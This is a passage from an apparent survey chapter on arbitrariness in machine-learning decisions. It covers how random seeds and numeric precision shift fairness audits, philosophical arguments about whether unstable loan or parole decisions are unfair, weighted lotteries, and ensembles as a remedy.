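| COMPAS, by race | 13.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 9 | 12 |
| Adult, by sex | 20.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 10 | 10 |
| California employment, by sex | 0.3 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 8 | 0 |
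| New York mortgages, by race | 7.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 6 | 3 |
| California income, by sex | 7.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Taiwan credit, by sex | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns show the gaps after the conversion. The claim holds up well for Taiwan credit on every measure, and for California income on equalized odds. It fails for COMPAS, where the equalized odds gap is about 0.11. Since that figure is an average over about a thousand forests, a few unusual training runs are unlikely to explain it. The first column shows that COMPAS is also far from statistical parity.

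#### Gaps among the people who remain

Cooper and colleagues account for arbitrariness with an ensemble that abstains from predicting for anyone whose self-consistency is below 0.75, and then compute the gaps for the remaining people. With random forests on COMPAS, this excludes about 54% of defendants. The small published gaps were there before the exclusion. But among the remaining defendants, the gap in positive predictions grows from 13.0 to 24.3 points, and the gap in the false negative rate, after the same conversion, from 12 to 27 points.

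On Adult, the published gap in false negatives shrinks from 6.3 to 4.1 points after abstention, but the gap in the false negative rate grows from 10 to 17 points. Somebody still has to decide about the excluded people, for whom the models' error rate was close to 40%, compared with 17% for everyone. The gap for the whole procedure would depend on those decisions.

The experiments show that one or a few models are a poor basis for judging how unfair a training process is. On some tasks, though, a sizeable gap remains in the average of many models, so an intervention still has something to correct. The experiments don't show that most of the unfairness on benchmarks is an artefact.

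### Retraining with the same data

Changing only the seed can also shift a fairness measure. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, recount two earlier findings. Baldini and colleagues reported in 2022 that the seed alone could move a toxic-text classifier from the best to the worst position in a trade-off between fairness and performance. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, found that group fairness measures vary sharply between training runs, mainly because of the order of the training data.

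Ginjala and colleagues looked for the same effect in speech recognition. They adapted an existing language model that transcribes speech, using 460 hours of recorded English, and compared how well it transcribed different groups of speakers. Their main measure was the difference between the highest and lowest group word error rates, divided by the overall word error rate. They varied the seed and how strongly the model compressed the audio, a design choice one would expect to matter. Every run started from the same trained weights, so differences between seeds could not come from random starting weights.

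On a grid of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. Compression accounted for most of the variation in the gender and age gaps (87.5% and 90.8%). A single run would therefore have been more informative about the gender and age gaps than about the ethnic gap, but nobody could have known this without retraining.

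The usual error bars would have missed much of the variation. For Black speakers, the group with the most errors, the word error rate ranged over 4.68 points across six seeds. Resampling the test recordings for one model gave a 95% interval only 1.76 points wide. When the team enlarged another test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, that kind of interval became nine times narrower for one measure of the gap between accents, but the standard deviation across seeds hardly changed, from 1.273 to 1.219. This is the case where people's outcomes move together and a larger test set does not help. (That measure mostly followed overall accuracy, however, with a correlation of 0.94, whereas the ethnicity measure depended on it much less.)

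Ordinary validation did not reveal the problem either. The six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers. The model that did best on the held-out recordings did worst on Common Voice.

Training on 960 hours of more varied data reduced the number of comparisons in which the seed mattered more than compression from 23 of 30 to 6. The study covers one family of models and only six seeds at its main setting, and transcription differs from accepting or refusing applicants, so its percentages are weak evidence about lending, though its method is easier to apply there.

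If the gap has a standard deviation of σ across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so chance alone keeps that difference below

1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ

about 95% of the time. For the gap between ethnic groups, this gives a threshold of 0.30. For the lender, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the difference between true positive rates, it gives 0.14. Two interventions with single-run results of 0.15 and 0.05 would be too close to rank.

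### The same model with different arithmetic

Even if the lender never retrains the model, its decisions can still depend on how a computer evaluates it. Computers round numbers, and graphics processors (GPUs) often round more coarsely to save time. An applicant whose score is 0.50001 on one machine may get 0.49999 on another.

*Same Model, Different People* measures how often this happens and whether it changes the result of a fairness audit. The study kept the models, records, thresholds and audit code fixed. The models predicted income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission. They included logistic regression, a small neural network, boosted trees and two language models with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters. The language models classified each record from a written description.

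#### Changes in rounding only

Compared with a 64-bit reference, strict 32-bit arithmetic changed none of the smaller language model's 204,204 decisions on three GPUs. TF32, a faster format that rounds numbers more coarsely before multiplying them, changed 41 decisions on one NVIDIA GPU and 39 on another. Only 38% of the decisions that changed on either GPU changed on both, so the hardware and its software affected who got a different result. Everyone whose decision changed had a score very near the threshold.

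The audits checked whether gaps were at most 0.05, whether they were statistically significant, whether groups were equivalent, how the models ranked, and whether they met the four-fifths rule. Changing only the arithmetic overturned no verdicts in the tests the team had specified in advance, which weighted all records equally and produced 84 verdicts for each language model and 144 for the other models. When the team weighted the census records to represent the population, one verdict changed because a statistical parity gap rose from 0.04999, just under the 0.05 limit, to 0.0501 on one GPU and 0.0503 on the other.

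This is reassuring about ordinary precision changes. It also makes sense, because a few dozen changed decisions among thousands of people can't move a group's average far. Retraining with a new seed mattered more, changing 6 of the small neural network's 60 verdicts.

Rounding should not affect the whole-number scoring systems that Singh and Castillo trained, because 16-bit and wider formats store small whole numbers exactly.

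#### Changes in the serving configuration

Companies often run models in more compressed formats and with different software. These changes can alter the stored weights and the order of calculations as well as the rounding, so arithmetic alone may not explain their effects. Serving the smaller language model in FP8, an 8-bit format, changed 3,654 of its decisions, or 1.8%. On the readmission task it changed 4.1%, although the model performed close to chance there.

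Across the smaller language model and the non-language models, such configurations changed 12 rankings, 6 verdicts on whether a gap was within 0.05, 5 on significance, 2 on equivalence and none under the four-fifths rule. For the larger language model, they changed 2 rankings and 2 gap verdicts.

Both of those gap verdicts came from one audit of employment predictions for men and women:

| | Strict 32-bit | FP8 serving | FP8, same number selected |
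|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people selected | 45% | 54% | 45% |
| Statistical parity gap | 0.0567 | 0.0417 | 0.0541 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.0515 | 0.0394 | 0.0481 |

The study defines the equalized odds gap as the larger of the two differences in error rates, whereas the lender averages them. FP8 passed both the statistical parity and equalized odds tests at a limit of 0.05, and the reference failed both. But FP8 also selected many more people. With the number selected held constant, FP8 failed statistical parity, and the remaining changes in both gaps were small enough to be due to chance. The paper does not conclude that FP8 is fairer.

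At the thresholds used for the main results, every gap verdict that a configuration changed was already uncertain because of the size of the test sample. Across the smaller language model, logistic regression and the neural network, 17 verdicts had a 95% interval that contained the limit of 0.05, and 6 of them changed. None of the other 43 verdicts did. An evaluator who reported the intervals would have known in advance which verdicts might change.

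### What to report beside the curve

An evaluator can show the variation by plotting every run as a faint dot and marking the average for each setting. If the plot gets too crowded, the evaluator can instead show one interval for accuracy and another for the gap. The evaluator also needs to report the disagreement between runs separately, for each setting and each group, because models with similar accuracy and similar gaps can still accept different people.

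Suppose the lender retrains three of its settings with the same 20 seeds and gets these results:

| Setting | Accuracy, 20 runs | Equalized odds gap, 20 runs | Average self-consistency, group A | Average self-consistency, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 78% to 82% | 0.06 to 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Strong | 76.5% to 80.5% | 0.01 to 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Strongest | 73% to 78% | 0.01 to 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

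On the original curve, the strongest setting had a clear advantage, with a gap of 0.01 instead of 0.05. Here the two ranges overlap almost entirely, while the loss of accuracy is still visible. The last column also shows a drawback that neither axis of the curve measures. Moving from the base model to the strong setting makes decisions less stable mainly for group B, which may be the group the intervention was supposed to help.

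#### How many runs, and what varied

Ginjala and colleagues turn the spread across seeds into a budget. To detect a true difference d between two settings' average gaps with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, each setting needs about

15.7 × σ² / d² runs

With a standard deviation of 0.05, the lender would need 16 runs per setting to detect a difference of 0.05, and 44 to detect one of 0.03. These numbers are rough because the standard deviation has to be estimated from a few trial runs. Ginjala and colleagues describe their own estimates as accurate only to an order of magnitude, and they found that the number of runs needed changed when they used more training data.

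An average over runs works for comparing methods, but the lender will deploy only one model. The lender should report that model's own gap, with an interval for the uncertainty from the test sample, and mark where the model falls in the cloud of runs. If the lender chose the model because its gap was the smallest of 20, it needs to measure the gap again on people whose data were not used to make the choice.

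The number of runs is hard to interpret unless the report states what changed between them. New seeds, resampled records, a different intervention and a different GPU each test different sources of variation. *Exploring Predictive Arbitrariness as Unfairness via Predictive Multiplicity and Predictive Churn* (2023) compares disagreement among equally good models with churn, the share of predictions that flip when a company updates its model with new data, and finds that they measure distinct kinds of arbitrariness. A lender that retrains every month should therefore report churn between successive models as well as the spread across seeds.

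#### The audit stability protocol

*Same Model, Different People* proposes a reporting procedure for the part of the problem that remains when the model is fixed. It calls a full description of the numerical settings, software and hardware an "execution contract". The auditor follows six steps:

1. Declare the acceptable contracts before scoring anyone, including the one in actual use and a strict reference, along with the groups, weights and tests.
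2. Check on every run that the computer really uses the declared settings.
3. Score the same records at least twice under each contract.
4. Record the decisions that change, and the lowest and highest value of each fairness measure over all runs. This range is the "stability interval".
5. Classify each verdict as robust if every run gives the same answer and as contract-dependent otherwise. For gaps and ratios, state separately whether the sampling interval leaves the verdict open.
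6. For a contract-dependent verdict, audit the configuration in actual use or narrow the list of acceptable contracts, and say which.

For example, on mortgage applications, the smaller language model's equalized odds gap by applicants' recorded sex had a stability interval of 0.0489 to 0.0680. The interval contains the 0.05 threshold, so whether the model passed depended on the configuration.

The auditor has to choose the contracts because the company under audit could otherwise pick a configuration that passes. Seeds carry the same risk, and an evaluator can reduce it the same way, by fixing the list of seeds in advance and publishing every result.

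The extra computing is affordable for small models. On one type of GPU, strict 32-bit scoring with the smaller language model cost about $42 per million decisions, compared with $10 for TF32. Access is a harder problem, because an auditor who can reach a model only through a vendor's online service can't verify the settings and, under the protocol, has to record them as unverified.

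## Is an unstable decision unfair to the person it concerns?

Suppose Ana applies for a loan and the lender's model refuses her. An equally accurate model, trained on the same data with a different random seed, would have accepted her. An auditor can measure how unstable the decision is, but whether Ana has a fair complaint is a moral question.

### Three complaints that are easy to confuse

Ben's records are nearly the same as Ana's. Ana might object that the lender accepted Ben and refused her, that another random seed would have changed the decision about her, or that she would have repaid. Each objection can be true while the others are false.

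The comparison with Ben concerns individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues defined in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They require that people who are similar for the purposes of a task get similar treatment. Their classifier M gives each person a probability for each outcome, and for any two people x and y it must satisfy

D( M(x), M(y) ) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures, from 0 to 1, how different the two people are in ways that matter to the task. D is the distance between their probabilities, which for a yes-or-no decision is the difference between their chances of acceptance. If Ana and Ben are 0.02 apart, their chances can differ by at most two percentage points. Somebody has to supply d, and people may disagree about who counts as similar.

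A model with a fixed threshold usually fails this test. In a line of 101 applicants, each 0.01 away from the next, a model that refuses the first and accepts the last must give opposite decisions to two nearly identical neighbours somewhere along the line. A randomised rule can pass by raising the chance of acceptance by one percentage point at each step, but an applicant in the middle could then apply twice and get two different answers. Treating similar people alike can therefore make any one person's treatment less predictable.

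In the table below, the lender deploys model 1 and could equally well have deployed model 2. Each row meets exactly one of the three standards.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Who would repay | Similar people treated alike by model 1 | Same decisions from both models | Model 1 right about both people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses both | Accepts both | Both | Yes | No | No |
| Accepts Ben, refuses Ana | Accepts Ben, refuses Ana | Both | No | Yes | No |
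| Accepts Ana, refuses Ben | Accepts Ben, refuses Ana | Only Ana | No | No | Yes |

Being right about a person matters most to that person, but it is the hardest of the three to check. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that we can usually pick the better of two predictions in hindsight, such as 0.6 and 0.4 for an event that then happens, but that comparing predictions one at a time cannot validate the method behind them. The lender lacks even that hindsight when it refuses an applicant, because it never learns whether she would have repaid. But it can check on the day of the decision whether other models would have accepted her.

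### The argument from arbitrariness

The case for calling Ana's refusal unfair goes like this:

1. Anyone who makes a serious decision about a person owes that person a reason that bears on them.
2. A random seed is no such reason.
3. For some people, the seed settles the outcome.
4. Those people therefore lack a justification to which they have a right.

Black and colleagues explain why the problem is easy to miss. Lenders could justify using a particular model by saying it was the most accurate. That justification works only if a single model is the most accurate. When several tie, accuracy is a good reason for rejecting all the worse models, but not for choosing one that refuses Ana over one that accepts her.

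#### Does the seed settle the outcome?

Black and colleagues also point out that, at least in theory, there is an equally accurate model that would reverse the prediction for any given person. Reversing a model's predictions for Ana and one other person leaves its accuracy unchanged if the model was right about one of them and wrong about the other.

But then everyone the lender refuses has the same complaint, including applicants who are almost certain to default. The third premise is more plausible if it covers only models that a sensible training process would produce. If 99 of 100 retrained models refuse Ana, her records explain the refusal, even though one model would have approved her. If the models split evenly, her records don't settle the outcome, so it depends on the random seed. Self-consistency is high in the first case and low in the second. The experiments on fairness interventions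 showed that the share of people near an even split varies widely with the data and the method.

#### Is the seed the reason?

The lender might reply that it refused Ana because her debts are high for her income, and that the seed was not one of its reasons. The deployed model applies the same rule to everyone, so it would refuse anyone else with the same records. Black and colleagues cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who makes the related point that no one has a right to one model over an equally accurate alternative.

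This is a good answer to a charge of favouritism, but it doesn't explain why the lender uses a rule that counts Ana's debts as too high when an equally accurate rule would not. The consistency may not last long. If the lender retrains its model every month, it could refuse Ana in March and accept her in April even though her finances haven't changed.

The second premise also applies to choices other than the seed. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, distinguishes three kinds of choice that developers make. They make intentional choices knowing the effects, and conventional ones out of habit or convenience. Arbitrary choices, such as the seed, have effects that nobody can predict before training. Most real choices are a mixture. A lender that uses a neural network because its competitors do has no better reason to give Ana than one that picked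 a seed at random. Her refusal could be the same under every seed and still depend on a default setting that nobody thought about.

### Does a lender owe anyone a reason?

In 2022, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman rejected the first premise as a general rule. In their view, a single arbitrary decision by an employer or lender does not wrong anyone unless some other right makes the arbitrariness matter.

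They reach this conclusion by considering what "arbitrary" could mean. A model is a rule, so the decision isn't arbitrary in the sense of following no rule. Nor is it enough that the decision was unpredictable, since people have no general right to predict what a lender will do. The most plausible remaining meaning is that the decision was unreasonable because it did not serve the lender's own goals. But then Ana would be claiming that the lender owes it to her to pursue its own profits competently, which is a strange obligation to have to a stranger. And if two models are equally accurate, choosing between them by random seed may not reduce profits.

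Creel and Hellman think there are limits on how lenders may treat applicants. Refusing Ana because of her race would wrong her even if it were profitable, so arbitrariness is not what makes it wrong. If the lender announced its criteria and then used others, it would wrong her by breaking a promise.

Their argument is persuasive for a business that has few duties to its applicants, but weaker where such duties exist. A doctor has to act in the patient's interest, and a court has to decide each case on its merits, so a patient or a defendant can demand a reason without dictating how anyone makes money. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which examines medical models, leaves open how far patients have a right to consistent treatment.

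Black and colleagues think even lenders owe applicants more than this, and they cite two US laws in support. According to its legislative record, one purpose of the Fair Credit Reporting Act is to protect consumers from "inaccurate or arbitrary information" in credit reports. When Black and colleagues wrote in 2022, both that act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act required lenders to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal, whether or not they could borrow elsewhere.

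These laws offer less support than they seem to. Black and colleagues acknowledge that, unless someone shows a disparity between groups, the laws require an explanation of the decision but no justification of the method. An explanation also serves purposes that have little to do with arbitrariness, such as exposing discrimination, letting Ana correct an error in her file, or showing her what to change before she applies again.

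European law comes closer to requiring consistency. Singh and Castillo note that the EU's AI Act classifies the prediction of reoffending as high-risk and requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and resilient to inconsistencies. Those duties do not apply yet, because an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). Even then, a robustness requirement would not obviously entitle a prisoner to the same prediction from every equally good model.

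### Refused by one lender or by all of them

Creel and Hellman do see a serious wrong when the same arbitrary rule shuts a person out in many places. Suppose half of all equally accurate models refuse Ana, and she applies to five lenders. If each lender trains its own model independently, the chance that all five refuse her is

(1/2)⁵ ≈ 3%

If all five lenders buy the same model, Ana has a 50% chance of getting no loan at all. Sharing a model changes only this risk. Each refusal is just as arbitrary as it would be if the lenders used separate models, and Ana can still expect 2.5 offers on average.

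Shared models are common in hiring. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor, HireVue. Each company may have its own version of the model, but the results can still be correlated. Firms that build their own models can also end up with similar ones if they use the same data or, as Ganesh and colleagues warn, the same conventional settings.

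On this view, disagreement between lenders' models protects applicants. Black and colleagues discuss a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three US credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale took this as a sign that many of the assessments were arbitrary. But the same differences mean that someone with a bad score from one bureau may still get credit from a lender that uses another. Both readings can be right, though the differences help Ana only if lenders use different bureaus.

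A perfectly stable rule can exclude someone as completely as an unstable one. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting a person out of a whole area of life needs a justification whether or not the rule is arbitrary, and that an arbitrary rule doesn't have one. They would therefore rather stop the same rule from being applied everywhere than remove its arbitrariness.

That remedy does little for a prisoner seeking parole, who can't take the case to a competing authority, so a single refusal excludes them completely. The dispute over whether one arbitrary decision is wrong therefore matters most for markets, where people have alternatives. For courts and public agencies, Creel and Hellman's own concern about exclusion is a reason to worry about even a single arbitrary decision.

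### When the evidence favours neither answer

Suppose half of the people with the same records as Ana repay their loans. Any decision about her then has a 50% chance of being wrong, whichever model makes it. If half the models approve her and half reject her, their disagreement correctly reflects the evidence. The lender can't give her a better reason for its decision because the records don't contain one.

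This situation may be common. Jain and colleagues discuss a newer version of the Adult census data, where the task is again to predict who has a high income. In it, 95% of people have the same recorded features as someone in the other income group, so no model could classify all of them correctly from those features alone.

But models can also disagree because they were trained on too little data. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish the uncertainty that more data would not remove from the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample. If Ana has a rare occupation and the lender's records include only ten people with that occupation, retrained models may disagree about her even if people like her nearly always repay. She could then reasonably say that the lender should have found out more before refusing her.

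A fairness intervention can also destabilize the score of someone whose case was clear, as it did for some students Long and colleagues studied. The lender can't defend that instability by saying the evidence was evenly balanced, because the base models agreed.

#### Stable and wrong

Carl would also repay his loan, but every model rejects him, so he doesn't have even the chance that Ana has with another seed or another lender. Yet only Ana can complain that her decision was arbitrary. Most people would rather be in her position, so instability can't be the worst thing a model does to someone. An intervention that made every model reject Ana would remove her complaint but leave her worse off.

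Ana's complaint can still be valid even if Carl suffers a greater wrong. Their cases also differ in practice, because the lender can find out before it decides that its models give conflicting predictions for Ana, and can review her application again, but it has no such warning about Carl.

### A lottery for scarce places

Jain and colleagues argue that some decisions should be random. They start from the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, in which a person has a claim to a good when fairness is a reason to give it to them. Suppose two patients with equally strong claims need the same kidney. Whoever chooses one outright ignores the other's claim, while a lottery gives both a chance, which Broome considers the next best thing to receiving the kidney.

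Broome extends this to claims that are almost equal. Suppose claims depend on the chance of surviving after the transplant, which is 0.51 for one patient and 0.49 for the other. A fixed ranking gives the second patient no chance at all. Jain and colleagues propose a weighted lottery, in which

chance of winning = own claim / sum of all remaining claims

The second patient now has a 49% chance. When there are several kidneys, the lottery draws one winner at a time and recalculates the chances after each draw.

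The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery can be very unfair when claims are very unequal. Jain and colleagues discuss a version in which one patient has a 99% chance of survival and the other a 1% chance, and the second patient gets the kidney once in a hundred draws. They therefore suggest a partial lottery that leaves clear cases alone. For example, with 100 places and 400 applicants, the 50 strongest applicants could get places outright, and the next 100 could enter a weighted draw for the other 50.

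In their simulations, this kind of partial lottery lowered the expected share of successful selections by less than 0.05, whatever fraction of applicants got places. When a quarter of applicants got places, claims followed a bell curve and there were more than two decision-makers, a loss of about 2% was enough to cut by more than 20% the number of people whom every decision-maker rejected. The team also tested the lottery on Swiss records, where the aim was to give job-search help to people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Choosing the quarter with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time, and the partial lottery lowered that by only 0.8%.

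#### Is a random seed already a lottery?

An unstable decision is unfair in one respect. Jain and colleagues describe a lottery in which a person's weight is the share of retrained models that place them among the top candidates. Before the lender trains its model with a single random seed, Ana's chance of being selected is roughly equal to that weight. Much as in a partial lottery, people with clear cases are nearly certain of their result, while the results of people near the cut-off depend on the seed.

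But a single draw of the seed applies to every application that the model will process. If Ana is unlucky, she will be unlucky again when she reapplies, and at every other lender that uses the model. Nobody decided to hold a lottery, either. Black and colleagues distinguish a random choice, which someone deliberately leaves to chance, from an arbitrary one, which someone makes without thinking or without knowing that there was a choice. Holding an open lottery for each decision would fix both problems. It wouldn't help if the models disagreed about Ana because the lender had too little data about people like her, since her weight in the lottery would then reflect the lender's ignorance instead of the strength of her claim.

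The argument for lotteries also depends on scarcity. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice because a defendant has a right to be judged on the facts of the case, regardless of other defendants' claims. A lender with enough money for every good loan doesn't need to ration them, so the argument does little to justify refusing Ana by chance. It is much stronger for jobs, university places and organs.

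### What do people outside the field think?

In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 358 US adults about conflicting models. Each person considered one of eight uses of a model, such as detecting tumours, selecting people for tax audits or upgrading airline seats. They rated the model's fairness, learned that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but made different decisions, and then rated the first model's fairness again.

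Overall, the ratings did not change significantly. On a scale from −3 to 3, average agreement that the model would make good or fair decisions fell by 0.12, while average agreement that using it was appropriate rose by 0.13.

People did care what should happen when the two models disagreed. Participants repeatedly chose between two possible responses. They picked a human expert in 79.5% of the comparisons that included that option, and a random choice in 27.9% of those that included it. Using the first model's decision was also unpopular, though less so than a random choice. People preferred the expert even more strongly when the stakes were high.

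For an applicant who deals with the model only once, a decision by whichever model the lender happened to train is hardly different from a coin toss. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people who object to chance may imagine dealing with the model repeatedly, or may value its predictability and accountability. But before they saw any options, many participants suggested a random draw for seat upgrades, which are scarce and to which most passengers have similar claims.

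The survey is weak evidence that instability doesn't bother people. All the situations were hypothetical, and nobody was in Ana's position of learning that their own decision would have changed under the second model. The researchers expect that learning this would lower the ratings. They also described a good model as one that agrees with human experts, which may have made experts seem the natural choice to settle disagreements. Jain and colleagues note that judges often disagree with each other about the same case, and with their own earlier decisions in similar cases, so a human reviewer doesn't necessarily make the result less arbitrary.

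### When a person makes the final decision

The argument's third premise is that the seed determines the outcome. Where people make the final decision, the seed may determine only the score they see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such differences in scores affect the outcome, using 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2022 admissions cycle.

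The team trained two models to predict admission from the university's past decisions. One used applications from the previous year and the other used applications from the previous two years, so the models differed in their training data and not only in the seed. On the same set of past applications, the first model ranked an admitted applicant above a rejected one 87% of the time, and the second 88%. Each model gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73.2% of applicants, and the average difference over all applicants was 1.5 points.

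A computer then chose at random which of the two scores to show the admissions officers, who did not know which model had produced it. Deliberately showing some applicants' worse score would have been unethical, but the random choice avoided this because nobody had good reason to think either model would be worse for the coming year. Still, whenever the scores differed, the random choice determined whether the officers saw the better or the worse one.

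Whether officers saw an applicant's better score made little difference to admission. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the better score and 4.0% when they did not. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

The 95% interval for the effect runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. That rules out a large effect on the number of people admitted, but a rise from 4.0% to 5.1% would still increase an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The better score could also have helped some people and hurt others, which the average would not show.

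If officers relied heavily on the scores, larger differences between an applicant's two scores should have had larger effects on admission. The results don't show this pattern. The published breakdown gives the wrong sign for the effects on applicants whom the first model scored higher, as the admission rates printed beside them show. With the signs corrected, the better score raised admission by about 2.4 percentage points when the two scores were three apart and lowered it by about 4.3 points when they were five apart. Both estimates come from small numbers of admitted applicants, and an officer who trusted the scores would be unlikely to react in opposite directions.

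Lee and colleagues suggest that the officers may have given the scores little weight, or may have used them but ignored modest differences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which the team takes as a sign that the scores mattered. But the models had learned to predict admission from past decisions, so the rates would have risen in much the same way if no officer had looked at a score.

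The choice of model usually changed these applicants' scores but, as far as anyone can detect, seldom changed the decisions. This weakens the argument from arbitrariness in places that work like this admissions office, where experienced officers also read essays and recommendation letters and the university used no score as a cut-off. But Ana's lender accepts or refuses automatically, so a different score can change her outcome directly.

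The admissions result may not hold in other settings where people make the final decision. Lee and colleagues cite research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on felony sentencing in Virginia, where higher risk scores led judges to give longer sentences and lower scores led to shorter ones. A defendant there could spend more time in prison because of a choice between two equally accurate models. Any institution that already has two such models could repeat the admissions experiment to find out whether the models' disagreement changes its own staff's decisions.

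## What can make decisions more stable, and at what cost?

A lender that decides automatically, like Ana's, can make fewer of its decisions depend on the random seed. It can average many models, send contested applications to a person, use past outcomes to find out which of two models is wrong, or choose a model or a rule for a stated reason. These remedies help different people, and all leave some choices unexplained.

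### Averaging many models

The lender can average the scores of all its retrained models and compare the average with the threshold, instead of deploying just one model. Long and colleagues recommend such an ensemble for models that have gone through a fairness intervention, and prove that the averaged scores stabilize as the number of models grows.

Suppose the lender trains m models on the same data with independent seeds and averages them, then trains another m and averages those. For any one person and any difference ν,

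chance that the two averages differ by ν or more ≤ 4 × exp( −ν²m / 2 )

The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which limits the probability that a quantity is far from its expected value when it depends on many independent inputs and no single input can change it much. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so replacing one model changes the average by at most 1/m. The probability that an average is t or more away from its expected value is therefore at most 2 × exp(−2t²m). Both averages have the same expected value, so if they differ by ν or more, at least one is ν/2 or more away from it. Setting t to ν/2 gives 2 × exp(−ν²m/2) for each average, and adding the two gives the theorem's bound.

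The guarantee requires many models. For a score difference of 0.1, the bound guarantees 95% agreement for one person only with about 877 models or more. With 30 models, the right-hand side is 3.4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The bound for n people is n times as large, but the same guarantee for 10,000 applicants at once requires about 2,719 models, only roughly three times as many as for one person.

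In experiments, far fewer models were enough. Long and colleagues averaged random forests corrected with exponentiated gradient reduction and compared ten such ensembles. Using 30 models per ensemble on ENEM, the Brazilian exam data, and 17 on HSLS, the US school survey, reduced the score spread of the least stable students to the level of the base forests. The ensembles' equalized odds gap stayed small, averaging 0.06 on one data set and 0.04 on the other.

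The theorem and the experiments are compatible, because the theorem has to hold for the most erratic scores possible. Its proof also uses a looser bound than necessary. Applying the inequality once, to the difference between the two averages, would reduce the number of models required from 877 to 369. Real scores usually vary less than the worst case, and the average of m scores with a spread of σ has a spread of σ/√m. For someone whose scores have a spread of 0.15, two averages of about 18 models each will be within 0.1 of each other 95% of the time. For someone whose models split evenly between 0 and 1, each average needs about 190 models.

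The weights can be unequal, as long as no single model has too much weight. If one model has half the weight, the spread of the ensemble cannot fall below half the spread of a single model, however many others the lender adds.

#### People near the threshold

Averaging the scores of several models can make a person's score more stable without making the decision more stable. Suppose half of all retrained models give Ana a score of 1 and the other half give her 0. Her average over 30 models will usually lie between 0.32 and 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.5 for a single model. But the average is as likely to fall below 0.5 as above it, so two ensembles still give her opposite decisions about half the time. Adding more models brings the average closer to 0.5 but doesn't make either decision more likely.

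The next table shows how often two independent majority votes conflict about a person, depending on how the underlying models split:

| Share of models that accept | Two single models | Two votes of 31 models | Two votes of 101 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 49.5% | 41% | 26% |
| 60% | 48% | 22% | 4% |
| 70% | 42% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Majority voting makes decisions much more stable for people on whom the models split 70–30, but it doesn't help when the split is even. Cooper and colleagues object to plain majority votes for this reason. If 51 of 101 models favour one decision, the outcome might reverse with 103 models, so it still depends on an arbitrary choice of how many models vote.

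A second theorem by Long and colleagues covers decisions, and it needs an assumption about these people. Let θ be a limit on the share of people whose average score is within δ of 0.5. Two equally weighted ensembles then agree about all n people with probability at least

1 − n × ( 4 × exp( −2δ²m ) + 2θ )

The exponential term vanishes as m grows, but 2θ does not. If 1% of people are that close to the threshold, the theorem gives no guarantee for a group of 50 or more, however large the ensemble is. Long and colleagues point out that models corrected for fairness mostly give scores near 0 or 1. That is true of single models, but the theorem requires it of the averages, and the average is 0.5 when models split evenly between 0 and 1.

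#### Why an average of fair models can be unfair

Suppose three models each accept 30 of the 100 people in group A and 30 of the 100 in group B, so all three satisfy statistical parity. In group A they accept the same 30 people. In group B they accept three sets of 30 that don't overlap. A majority vote then accepts 30 people from A and nobody from B.

The average score is 0.30 in both groups, so averaging alone does not create a gap between them. The gap appears when the ensemble compares each person's average with 0.5, because 90 people in group B have an average of one third. Before the lender picked a model, each of them had a one-in-three chance of a loan, but the ensemble is certain to refuse them. When decisions about one group are less stable, voting can therefore reduce that group's acceptances even though every model in the ensemble is fair.

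Long and colleagues saw no such failure in their experiments, but they have no proof that rules it out, which they attribute to the non-convexity of fairness constraints. The lender should measure the gap on the ensemble itself. It could also reverse the order by averaging the base models first and then setting group thresholds on the averaged scores, so that the intervention applies to the model the lender will use.

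Averaging usually improves accuracy because it cancels errors that only a minority of the models make. Of the five models with rotating errors, four are right about each person, so their majority vote makes no mistakes. When the models all make the same errors, the majority vote makes them too.

Ensembles take more computing time. Exponentiated gradient reduction already trains a model many times, and an ensemble of 30 repeats that process 30 times. Singh and Castillo object that an ensemble is also harder to interpret, which matters when a prisoner or a borrower asks for reasons. An ensemble also removes only the variation it averages over. A different fairness intervention, or next year's data, could produce another stable ensemble that refuses different people.

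### Leaving contested cases to someone else

Since voting cannot settle even splits, Cooper and colleagues let the ensemble decline to decide. Their algorithm takes a minimum level of self-consistency, κ, and works as follows:

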